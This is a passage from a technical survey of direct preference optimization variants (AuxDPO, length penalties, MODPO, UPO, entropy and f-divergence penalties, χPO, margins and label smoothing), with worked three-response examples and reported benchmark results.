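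The implicit reward differences in this family are −2θ for a over b, θ for b over c and −θ for a over c. The true differences are 1, 1 and 2. Matching the true differences requires a negative θ for two of the comparisons but θ = 1 for b over c, so DPO has to compromise. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it does so by projection. Among the rewards the policy can express, DPO picks the one whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. The weights don't matter if the policy can express the true reward, but otherwise they can determine which reward DPO picks.

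With 50 comparisons of b and c, and five of each other pair, the projection gives θ = 0.40. The policy then produces a, b and c with probabilities of 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32, so a, the best response, becomes the least likely. The average reward falls from 1.00 under the untrained reference to 0.90. If people's preferences stay the same but the dataset has ten comparisons of every pair, θ is −0.43, the best response is the most likely, and the average reward is 1.17.

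RLHF with the true reward can't do this. Its policy class includes the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero, so the optimal policy's reward must be at least as high as the reference's. This holds however small the class is, as long as training finds the optimum.

### AuxDPO: extra variables that bring the solution back

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, which gives the score some freedom that the policy lacks. Each response y gets an auxiliary variable δ(y), a trainable number that training adds to its implicit reward inside the comparison:

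s(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + δ(y)

Left unconstrained, these offsets could explain all the preferences by themselves and the policy would have no reason to move. The constraint comes from looking at what RLHF does near the reference, which is where a large β keeps it. There the policy moves in proportion to the gradient of expected reward,

Σ π_ref(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y)

with the gradient taken at the reference. Two rewards that give the same sum lead to the same policy, to a first approximation. AuxDPO therefore requires the offsets to contribute nothing to it:

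Σ π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇log π(y) = 0

In a completely flexible model, the only offsets that satisfy this are constants for each prompt, which DPO ignores. A restricted model allows others. In the one-parameter example, ∇log π at the reference is −1 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c, so a and b must have equal offsets, while c's can take any value. A small change in θ moves probability between a and b and barely affects c, so c's reward hardly matters to the choice of θ and the policy doesn't need to reflect it.

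The offsets of a and b cancel when those two are compared, so −2θ must equal 1 and θ = −0.5. The score difference between b and c is then −0.5 plus the offset gap, so a gap of 1.5 gives the required 1. The same gap makes the difference between a and c equal to 2. All three comparisons fit exactly, so their frequencies no longer affect the answer.

The bandit results (a bandit is a problem with a single choice and a reward) agree with this calculation. The table also includes DPOP, a DPO variant with a penalty that keeps the winners' likelihood up, and, for comparison, the exact RLHF optimum within the one-parameter family:

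| Method | θ, mostly b–c pairs | Average reward | θ, equal pairs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.97 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| DPOP | 0.10 | 0.97 | not reported | not reported |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 | −0.50 | 1.20 |
| Exact RLHF optimum | −1.00 | 1.42 | −1.00 | 1.42 |

AuxDPO stops halfway to the exact optimum because its constraint uses a first-order approximation, and at β = 1 the policy moves too far for that approximation to hold. It still scores 1.12 on the penalized objective, close to the optimum's 1.15, while DPO scores 0.84 on the lopsided data. The paper's guarantee applies only when β is large enough. At β = 10, AuxDPO's θ differs from the optimal value by about 5%.

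The AuxDPO policy produces a, b and c with probabilities of 0.51, 0.19 and 0.30, so its implicit reward still places c above b by 0.5, although b is better by 1 under the true reward. To recover the true differences, an auditor needs the full score, which requires the offsets as well as the two models. That score has reward fit, but it fails policy optimality as defined for an unrestricted policy, because the offsets vary from response to response. This failure is deliberate, since the policy approximates the best one in this small family for the true reward, and such a policy's implicit reward can't also match the true reward.

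For language models, the sum covers too many texts to compute exactly, so Gopalan and colleagues estimate it from the training data. They store two offsets per preference pair and add the squared length of the estimated sum to the loss as a penalty, computing it separately for each batch when the model is large. A batch contains only a handful of gradients in a space of up to eight billion dimensions. Unless those gradients are linearly dependent, the estimated sum is zero only when every offset is zero, which reduces AuxDPO to plain DPO. The implementation avoids this by adding a small bonus for larger offsets, and it also caps their size. The learned offsets therefore satisfy the constraint only roughly.

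AuxDPO's measured gains are nonetheless large. The experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, and tested them on RewardBench v2 (preference pairs) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects). Each model was trained either on part of the test set's own data or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Accuracy was measured as how often a model gives the better response a higher probability than the worse one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, test set and training data. On RewardBench v2 after UltraFeedback training, AuxDPO improved the 8B model's accuracy by 32% relative to the starting point, compared with 14% for DPO. It improved the Qwen model's accuracy by 18%, while DPO reduced it by 8%. IPO did better than AuxDPO in one combination, the 1B model on MMLU-Pro after UltraFeedback training.

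A second measure, whether the 8B model's own generated answers to MMLU-Pro questions are correct, gives a similar picture:

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

These results are good for AuxDPO as a training method but are weaker evidence that misspecification held DPO back. The experiments didn't include two-stage RLHF, so they can't show that AuxDPO moved the models toward the RLHF solution. The runs that trained only part of the network are better evidence. AuxDPO had a marked advantage when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, which is where a policy class too small for the reward should hurt most. AuxDPO also reserved more memory when training the 8B model, about 81 GiB on most of the GPUs compared with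 26 GiB for DPO.

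## Per-response offsets and changed divergences that keep a closed form

AuxDPO trains its offsets along with the policy to compensate for a model that is too small to express the true reward. A developer can instead fix each response's offset before training, for example to penalize length. The developer can then work out in advance how the offsets will change the trained policy, and can still recover the reward behind the labels. The same is true of some replacements for the KL penalty. Fixed offsets and these replacements are both policy-stage terms, because the developer changes the reinforcement learning objective and solves it before turning the solution into a loss.

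### A penalty on length

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from an objective that charges α for every token (word or piece of a word) in a response:

maximize E[r(y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here |y| is the response's length. The derivation of the KL-regularized optimum works for any reward, so r − α|y| can take the place of r:

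π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − α|y|)/β) / Z

The labels still reflect r, without the charge. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(y) = r̂(y) + α|y| + β log Z

where r̂ is the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref). The constant cancels in a comparison, as before, and the loss becomes

L(π) = −E[log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)]

The length term has a minus sign in the objective and a plus sign in the loss because the policy already reflects the length penalty, so the loss has to add it back to recover the labelers' reward. If the winner is ten tokens longer than the loser, the offset contributes 10α to the score difference and the policy has to account for only the rest.

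In the three-response example, let α = ln 2. Response a is two units long and the others are one, so the rewards after the length penalty are 0, 0 and −ln 2, and the policy is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Response a is no longer more likely than b, because the penalty on its extra unit equals its advantage in reward. With the wrong sign in the loss, the policy would be 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09, which gives the long response more probability than plain DPO does.

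| Response | True reward | Charge α\|y\| | Policy | Implicit reward | Implicit reward plus charge, shifted so that c is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 1.39 |
| b | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| c | 0 | 0.69 | 0.2 | −0.51 | 0 |

An auditor who doesn't know about the penalty concludes that people like a and b equally, but with α the auditor can add the penalty back and recover the true differences.

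The offset g(y) can be any number that the developer can compute for each response, not only one based on length. If g(y_w) − g(y_l) is added inside the logistic function, reward fit requires r̂ + g to equal r up to a constant, so the policy is the KL-regularized optimum of r − g. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any g, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref) − g, so the offset excludes no reward.

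Such an offset is separable, so the offsets for a over b and for b over c add up to the offset for a over c. One policy can therefore meet all three targets, and the mix of pairs in the data doesn't matter. Subtracting the implicit reward from the score leaves g(y), which is known but not constant, so this is the second of the five outcomes, a stated modified reward. A margin that follows the label, like the fixed target γ₀ that *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) subtracts from the winner's lead, is generally not separable.

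The same loss can also be read as plain DPO with a different reference, because

r̂(y) + g(y) = β log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(−g(y)/β)] )

In the length example, the tilted reference is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Multiplying these by exp(r) values of 4, 2 and 1 and rescaling gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 again. Under the formula, each extra token multiplies a response's odds by exp(−α/β). At α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, a hundred extra tokens divide the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. With the same α and β = 0.5, they divide the odds by about 7.

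### What the length penalty did in practice

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two human preference datasets, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and a set of Reddit post summaries. People preferred slightly longer responses in both. Winners averaged 79.6 tokens and losers 75.7 in the dialogues, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. Plain DPO greatly exaggerated this preference and produced answers about twice as long on average. Lower values of β gave longer answers. With the penalty, lengths stayed much closer to those of the supervised starting model.

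GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the responses people chose. At the same β, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on dialogue and lowered it slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Penalized models with a low β won close to 20% more often on dialogue and close to 15% more often on summaries than plain DPO at β = 0.5, which wrote answers of about the same length. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, so it is encouraging that win rates did not clearly fall when the penalty made answers shorter. However, the experiments used one model size and 256 sampled answers per setting.

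The researchers also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, and a negative correlation under a strong penalty. A shift in that direction is expected, since the implicit reward is r − α|y|. On answers that the trained models wrote, length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward, even with the penalty. Adding α|y| back to recover r would only make the reward rise faster with length. The correction is exact at the population minimizer, but it can't fix a reward that was poorly fitted on text outside the dataset.

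If the labelers' reward r is quality plus λ for each token, setting α = λ leaves a policy that is optimal for quality alone. The developer can't infer λ from the labels without a separate measure of quality, so the choice of α is a judgment about how much of the labelers' preference for length to remove.

### Several objectives at once

Zhou and colleagues use separable offsets to combine rewards such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), aims at the KL-regularized optimum of a weighted sum. With two rewards, the sum is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the developer has preference labels for r₁ and an already trained reward model for r₂. At the optimum the implicit reward equals the weighted sum up to a constant, so

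r₁(y) = [r̂(y) − w₂r₂(y)] / w₁ + constant

and the loss for the r₁ labels is

L(π) = −E[log σ( [r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − w₂(r₂(y_w) − r₂(y_l))] / w₁ )]

The offset has a minus sign here because r₂ is a benefit, not a cost. If r₂ is minus the length, the loss becomes length-penalized DPO with α = w₂/w₁ and β/w₁ in place of β.

In the three-response example, suppose r₁ is still the true reward and r₂ is a brevity bonus of ln 4 for b and c and zero for a. With equal weights, the combined rewards for a, b and c are ln 2, 1.5 ln 2 and ln 2, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.293, 0.414 and 0.293. The most likely response is now b, which does fairly well on both rewards. Its implicit reward is 0.35 above a's. Doubling that gap and subtracting b's bonus of 1.39 gives −0.69, which is the true r₁ of b minus that of a.

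Recovering r₁ requires the reward model that the developer used for r₂, including its errors, because a more accurate estimate of r₂ would give the wrong r₁. The auditor also needs the original β. The code multiplies the log ratio by β/w₁, and a reward computed with that multiplier is too large by a factor of 1/w₁.

The offset can provide the entire training signal. Zhou and colleagues note that when no preference labels exist, they can be assigned by coin flip. Such labels imply that r₁ is constant, so the loss is smallest when r̂ equals w₂r₂ up to a constant, and the policy learns only the known reward.

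In a safety test with simulated labels, where the true rewards were known, MODPO traded helpfulness against harmlessness at least as well as reinforcement learning on the same weighted sum. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, and reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning, and on long-form question answering it took 9.4 and 34.0. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, so they differ in how closely they approach it and how much compute they use. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), however, reports that existing methods of this kind consistently failed in its benchmark to reach the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't improve on one objective without losing on another.

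Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted sum is an assumption. The derivation works because r₁ can be calculated from the total and r₂. If the developer instead maximized the smaller of the two rewards, the combined reward would equal r₂ whenever r₂ was smaller, and nobody could recover r₁ from the policy for those responses. Developers can also combine objectives when the model generates text, without retraining it.

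### Unified Preference Optimization

Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, object to putting auxiliary rewards inside the comparison. MODPO's gradient always raises the probability of the labeled winner and lowers that of the loser. An auxiliary reward that strongly favors the loser only shrinks the weight on the pair toward zero.

This objection holds for a single labeled pair, but not for the average over noisy labels. Take the pair a–b with a length penalty of 3 ln 2, large enough that b should end up four times as likely as a. At the start of training, a pair that a won has a weight of 1/9 and a pair that b won has a weight of 8/9. Response a wins two times in three, so the pull toward a is 2/27 and the pull toward b is 8/27, and training moves toward b. The objection also holds for datasets with one label per pair, because the opposite label never appears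 and the opposing pull could come only from generalization from other prompts.

Their alternative, UPO, begins with the same kind of objective:

maximize E[r(y) + αA(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The advantage A is the auxiliary reward minus a learned baseline that depends only on the prompt. The baseline cancels, so the optimum is π_ref · exp((r + αA)/β)/Z. Up to this point UPO is another case of a separable offset. (The appendix swaps the two responses in the last steps of its Bradley-Terry derivation, so anyone who copies the formula should check the signs.)

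The method then departs from this loss. It leaves the preference loss as it is and adds a separate term that raises the log probability of each response in the data, weighted by exp(αA/β). This term pulls the policy toward π_aux, the optimum for the auxiliary reward alone. Badrinath and colleagues offer a proof that the combination still has the optimum of the joint objective, but it needs three assumptions that training doesn't satisfy:

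- The proof replaces the preference loss with the expected preference reward. These are different functions. Expected reward is highest when the policy always gives the best response, while the DPO loss already has its minimum at the KL-regularized optimum.
- It sets the weight of the added term to the one value at which the constants match.
- It measures the distance to π_aux with the reverse KL, while the training loss uses the forward KL.

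The three-response example shows the gap. With the length penalty of ln 2 as the auxiliary reward, π_aux is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the joint optimum is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Adding the forward KL from π_aux to the DPO loss produces that policy at no weight, because at the joint optimum the slope for a is zero only at a weight of 0.5 and the slope for c only at 0.22. With a weight of 0.5, the minimizer is 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. UPO as trained is therefore a reward-stage penalty, and subtracting αA from its implicit reward doesn't recover r.

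UPO still did well in the experiments, which covered five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. The auxiliary rewards were a safety classifier and a readability score, and the preference loss was Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs no pairs. GPT-4 rated UPO's answers above the dataset's chosen ones 32.3% of the time, compared with 22.1% for MODPO and 22.4% for DPO. On the riskiest tenth of prompts, the rate of safety violations was 28.2% for UPO, 46.8% for MODPO and 50.2% for DPO. MODPO barely differed from DPO, perhaps because fewer than 5% of the training responses were unsafe, so the safety offset was close to zero for most pairs. These results support UPO as a way of getting safer answers, but they don't test what its implicit reward means.

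### An entropy term in the objective

The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. A developer who wants varied answers can add τH(π) to the reinforcement learning objective. The KL penalty already contains an entropy term, so the two combine:

E[r(y)] + τH(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − (β + τ) log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)]

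As long as β + τ is positive, the unique maximizer is

π(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/(β+τ)) · exp(r(y)/(β + τ)) / Z

and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = (β + τ) log π(y) − β log π_ref(y) + constant

The loss compares the value of this expression for the winner with its value for the loser. In code, the only change from DPO is the coefficient of the policy's log probability. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, call the method H-DPO and write the coefficient as αβ, so their α equals 1 + τ/β.

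A uniform reference would hide part of the effect, so let the reference give a, b and c probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, with β = τ = 1. Plain DPO would give 0.421, 0.316 and 0.263. The entropy term flattens this to 0.376, 0.326 and 0.298:

| Response | Reference | Policy | log π − log π_ref, shifted | 2 log π − log π_ref, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.376 | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.326 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
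| c | 0.5 | 0.298 | 0 | 0 |

The usual log ratio puts a above c by 1.15 instead of 1.39. Substituting the optimal policy into r̂ shows where the error comes from:

r̂(y) = β/(β + τ) · [r(y) − τ log π_ref(y)] + constant

The usual log-ratio formula shrinks the reward and also adds a bonus to responses that were rare under the reference. This second effect can reverse a ranking. If the reference probabilities of a, b and c had been 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the log ratio would place c above a by 0.28, although a's true reward is higher by 1.39. The corrected formula gives the right answer for either reference.

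Omura and colleagues mostly want less entropy, which corresponds to a negative τ. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with three random seeds. Lowering α from 1 to 0.9 raised the score on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) from 26.4% to 28.8%, but scores varied by about two points between seeds, so the mathematics gain may be noise. The same change raised the score on instruction following (IFEval) from 59.6% to 60.9%. The best coding score (HumanEval) was 30.7% at α = 0.95, compared with 28.8% at α = 1. Entropy fell from 1.32 at α = 1 to 0.98 at α = 0.8, and rose to 1.72 at α = 1.2. A positive bonus helped on coding when the model had more than 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one to succeed.

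The H-DPO paper argues that its method is better founded than the common practice of training with plain DPO and then sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens the distribution without guaranteeing that the result is optimal. For whole responses, the two methods are the same at the optimum, because raising the plain DPO policy to the power 1/α and rescaling gives exactly the H-DPO policy. For α = 2, this can be checked by taking the square roots of the plain DPO probabilities 0.421, 0.316 and 0.263 and rescaling them. The argument still has force in practice because language models apply temperature to one token at a time, which produces a different distribution over whole texts.

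### Other divergences, and when they can be inverted

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives two reasons for replacing the KL penalty. The reverse KL tends to make a model's outputs less diverse, and it may be too weak to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the fitted reward. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) work out which replacements still lead to a DPO-style loss, and they call the resulting method f-DPO.

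Let u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). An f-divergence is the reference's average of f(u), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The reverse KL corresponds to f(u) = u log u and the forward KL to f(u) = −log u. The new objective is E[r(y)] minus β times the divergence. Its maximizer must have probabilities that sum to 1 and are never negative, and each requirement brings in a Lagrange multiplier:

r(y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ − m(y)

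The multiplier λ enforces the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. It is the same for every response, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The multiplier m(y) enforces π(y) ≥ 0. It is zero whenever π(y) is positive, but when π(y) is zero it can take any positive value, so it differs between responses and doesn't cancel.

A usable loss therefore requires that the optimum never gives a response zero probability. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds if the reference gives every response a positive probability, f′ is invertible, and f′ is undefined at zero. For the reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1 falls without limit as u approaches zero, so the first sliver of probability on a neglected response is always worth adding. The forward KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the α-divergences with α between 0 and 1 also pass. Total variation and the χ² divergence fail. For those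 that pass, the reward is

r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

and the loss compares β f′(u) for the two responses.

The χ² divergence, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)², shows what goes wrong. The slope at zero is only −1, so a sufficiently bad response gets no probability at all. In the three-response example with the uniform reference and β = 0.5, this happens to c. Any reward for c below about 0.29 would give the same policy, so the policy can't reveal how bad c is:

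| Penalty | f′(u) | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | a minus c, from β log u | a minus c, from β f′(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (plain DPO) | log u + 1 | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0.048 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 0.717 | 0.180 | 0.103 | 0.97 | 1.39 |
| χ² plus reverse KL | u + log u | 0.564 | 0.306 | 0.130 | 0.73 | 1.39 |
| χ² alone | u − 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | infinite | 1.10 |

### χ² preference optimization

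In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) adopt the solution in the table's third row. They want the χ² divergence for statistical reasons and add a KL term so that the formula can be inverted. Their method, χPO, replaces log u in the DPO loss with u + log u. The KL term can have any positive weight up to that of the χ² term without affecting their guarantee. The loss also clips score differences at twice the largest possible reward, which has no effect at the population minimizer because the true differences are smaller than that.

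The statistical reason for the χ² term is to limit overoptimization, in which a policy exploits errors in the fitted reward and its true quality declines. Training on labeled responses from the reference makes the fitted reward accurate on responses the reference often produces, and a policy's χ² divergence from the reference bounds how much of that accuracy is lost on the policy's responses. The χ² term also limits how much a high fitted reward can raise a response's probability. If rewards range from 0 to R, the mixed penalty allows π/π_ref to reach roughly 1 + R/β, while KL alone allows about exp(R/β).

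Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four responses. Response 0 has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 1/2. Responses 1 and 2 each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of labeled pairs. One of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and there is a fair chance that neither appears in the data. Response 3 has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. Suppose that response 1 is the good one but the fitted reward favors response 2. With n = 100 and β = 0.1, DPO then gives response 2 a probability of 60% and response 0 only 40%, for an average true reward of 0.20, compared with about 0.25 for the reference. With the same mistaken reward and β, χPO gives response 0 a probability of 93% and response 2 only 3%, for an average true reward of 0.47.

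Their main theorem generalizes this. The number of labels χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the reference's responses cover that policy, whereas for DPO it depends on how well they cover the worst policy in the class. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the optimum of the mixed objective. χPO does not give an auditor a better reward reading in such a case, because it fits the same wrong reward as DPO and differs only in how strongly the policy acts on it.

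A lemma in the same paper extends the self-optimality of implicit rewards to these penalties. Any policy π whose ratio π/π_ref lies in the domain of f′ is optimal for the reward β f′(π/π_ref) under the matching divergence. The policy alone therefore isn't enough to identify the penalty that produced it. For example, the probabilities 0.564, 0.306 and 0.130 are exactly optimal under the KL penalty if the reward for a exceeds the reward for c by 0.73, and under the mixed penalty if it does so by 1.39. An auditor has to know the training loss to tell which gap is the right one.

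### An entropy bonus outside the loss

Subtracting τH(π) from the finished DPO loss adds a reward-stage penalty, like the squared-probability penalty, even though it resembles H-DPO. No step of the derivation links the result to the entropy-regularized optimum of r.

With reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for a, b and c, β = τ = 1 and equally frequent pairs, the minimizer is 0.364, 0.329 and 0.307. The true reward difference between a and c is 1.39, but the usual log ratio gives 1.09 and the H-DPO formula gives 1.26. If the a–c pair is ten times as frequent as each of the others, the minimizer becomes 0.371, 0.333 and 0.296, and the H-DPO formula gives 1.37, although the true difference is unchanged. With equally frequent pairs, no single coefficient of log π gives both the a–c and b–c differences correctly, because the first requires 2.75 and the second 2.68.

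## Margins and label smoothing

A length penalty applies to a response whether it wins or loses. Margins and label smoothing depend on which response wins, so their adjustment switches sides when the label flips. This dependence breaks the closed form, except with some kinds of data or with some corrections.

### A constant margin

With a margin γ > 0, the loss on a labeled pair becomes

−log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − γ)

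With the margin, the preferred response's implicit reward must exceed the rejected response's by γ before the weight on the pair falls to one half. SimPO, a method related to DPO but without a reference policy, uses a constant margin of this kind.

Suppose people prefer the first response in a pair with probability p, and let u be its lead in implicit reward. The average loss is

−p log σ(u − γ) − (1 − p) log σ(−u − γ)

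Setting the slope to zero gives

p · σ(γ − u) = (1 − p) · σ(γ + u)

With o = p/(1 − p) for the odds, this is a quadratic equation in e^u, and its positive solution is

e^u = [o − 1 + √((o − 1)² + 4o·e^(−2γ))] / (2e^(−γ))

At γ = 0 the right-hand side is o, the plain DPO result. At γ = 1, odds of two to one give u = 1.20 and odds of four to one give u = 2.15. In the three-response example, a should therefore lead b by 1.20, b lead c by 1.20, and a lead c by 2.15. But the first two leads add to 2.40, so no reward fits all three comparisons.

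The targets are not additive because the margin's effect depends on how lopsided the preference is. If people split evenly, the pulls from the two kinds of label cancel and u is zero. A margin of 1 adds 0.51 to u for a two-to-one preference and 0.77 for a four-to-one preference, and the amount added approaches 1 as the preference approaches certainty.

Training can only produce a compromise, which depends on how often each pair appears. If all pairs are equally frequent, the gaps between a and b and between b and c are both 1.13, and the policy gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.70, 0.23 and 0.07. If the a–b pair is ten times as frequent as each of the others, the a–b gap is 1.19 and the b–c gap is 1.10, although people hold the two preferences equally strongly.

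A prompt with only one pair doesn't have this problem. There u is an increasing function of the odds, and an auditor who knows γ can invert it:

o = e^u · (1 + e^(u−γ)) / (e^u + e^(−γ))

We can recover odds of two to one from a fitted lead of 1.20, but only if the pair has labels in both directions, because with one-sided labels u grows without limit, as it does in plain DPO.

### What choice theory says about margins

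Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, offer a general defense of margins. They replace the Bradley-Terry model with a broader theory in which people may decline to choose. Under its axioms, every response has a utility, and the probability of choosing one response over another is F(z), where z is the difference in their utilities and F is increasing. F(z) and F(−z) may sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of abstaining.

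Their main theorem shows that any increasing training function can be paired with any increasing choice function through some strictly proper loss, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true probabilities. A developer therefore doesn't need to justify a new loss with a matching model of human choice. For margins, they add a lemma about two-outcome losses, which have one part for each outcome. Adding a constant to one part leaves the loss proper and shifts its argument by that constant. They conclude that the theory covers nonnegative margins.

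This doesn't answer the counterexample. Zhou and colleagues took the idea for the lemma's shift from home advantage in sports, where the home team gets the same bonus whether it wins or loses. If the first response is the home team and its bonus is c, the loss is −log σ(u + c) when it wins and −log σ(−u − c) when it loses, and the minimizer is the log odds minus c. A DPO margin instead changes sides with the winner, because training applies the same part of the loss to both outcomes. If the loss is asymmetric, properness then no longer provides its guarantee.

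At γ = 1 and p = 2/3, the fitted lead of 1.20 implies that people choose a 55% of the time, choose b 10% of the time and abstain 35% of the time, although nobody abstains in the example. The implied choice function also violates the theory's axiom that a response compared with a copy of itself must win half the time. With a margin of 1, the response wins only 27% of the time.

Abstention does, however, point to a kind of data for which the margin is right. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, relate their margins to the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, which adds ties to the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that the first response wins is σ(u − γ), the chance that the second wins is σ(−u − γ), and the chance of a tie works out to

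(e^(2γ) − 1) · σ(u − γ) · σ(−u − γ)

The log of this expression is, apart from a constant, the log probability of one win for each response. If a developer enters each tie as two comparisons, one won by each response, the margin loss is therefore the exact likelihood of the Rao-Kupper model and recovers the reward. With a true difference of ln 2 (about 0.69) and γ = 1, people choose a 42% of the time, b 16% of the time and call a tie 42% of the time. The fitted lead then equals the true difference, but it is 1.65 if the developer discards the ties.

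### Margins that depend on quality

Offset DPO (ODPO), which Amini and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a larger margin when the winner is much better than the loser. Whether this margin preserves the reward depends on how the developer computes it. Suppose the margin is α(q(y_w) − q(y_l)), where q(y) is a quality score, perhaps from human ratings. If the developer keeps the sign, so that the margin is negative when the lower-scoring response wins, this is a separable offset and the implicit reward becomes r + αq. An auditor with the scores can subtract αq. If q equals r, the implicit reward is (1 + α)r, and the policy is the one plain DPO would give with β divided by 1 + α.

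The margin stops being separable if the developer caps the difference, takes its logarithm, or uses only its size so that every winner has to clear a positive margin. The three-response example shows what this costs when q = r and α = 1:

| Margin | a over b | b over c | a over c | Sum of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Constant, γ = 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.15 | 2.40 |
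| Quality difference with its sign | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Size of the quality difference | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.51 | 2.01 |

If a program picks every winner by comparing quality scores, the winner always has the higher score, so the last two rows use the same margins. But then the same response wins every time a pair is labeled, and no finite reward fits the labels.

A theorem by Khorasani and colleagues gives an exact test for separability. The known margins for one prompt pass if some function h assigns a number to each response so that every margin equals h(winner) − h(loser). A constant positive margin fails if any pair of responses is labeled both ways, since h(a) − h(b) and h(b) − h(a) can't both be positive. Margins also fail if their signed sum around a triangle of responses isn't zero.

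Khorasani and colleagues use the test to determine when margins can help them learn a scale v(x) for each prompt, which is larger where judgments are noisier. Their datasets record how strongly an annotator preferred the winner, and they turn this strength into a margin. Choices alone can't determine the scale, because doubling both the rewards and the scale leaves every choice probability unchanged. They prove that margins can separate the scale from the reward differences only when no function h exists. Separable margins therefore can't help estimate the scale, although they keep the reward readable.

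They place the scale in one of two positions. Their "advantage-only" loss compares

(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l))/v(x) − margin

and their "whole-residual" loss compares

(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − margin)/v(x)

Without a margin, both losses reduce to plain DPO with β/v(x) in place of β, which preserves reward differences within a prompt up to a known factor. With a constant margin, the counterexample applies again. In the three-response example with a scale of 2 and a margin of 1, the targets for a over b and a over c are 2.40 and 4.31 under the advantage-only loss, and 1.80 and 3.46 under the whole-residual loss. The second number is not twice the first in either case. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their losses are not likelihoods for the strength labels; a likelihood would also require a model of the boundaries between strength categories.

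To fit the scale, they train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and compare the margins with each policy's implicit reward differences on the prompts it hasn't seen. A small network then predicts a scale between 1/2 and 2 from the prompt. They note that the scale may reflect errors in the auxiliary policies as well as noisy judgments. Their best method combines the whole-residual loss with length normalization. With Llama 3.1 8B on the HelpSteer3 preference data, it beat matched DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 prompts and 65% on 800, according to a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general instructions, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. These results are for the full combination, so we can't tell from them how much the margins contributed.

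### Label smoothing

Some labels are simply wrong. Label smoothing hedges against this by treating every label as if it had a chance ε of pointing the wrong way. The resulting loss, conservative DPO, goes back to a 2023 proposal by Mitchell. Let u_w be the winner's lead in implicit reward. The loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(u_w) − ε log σ(−u_w)

Since −log σ(−u) = −log σ(u) + u, it simplifies to

−log σ(u_w) + ε · u_w

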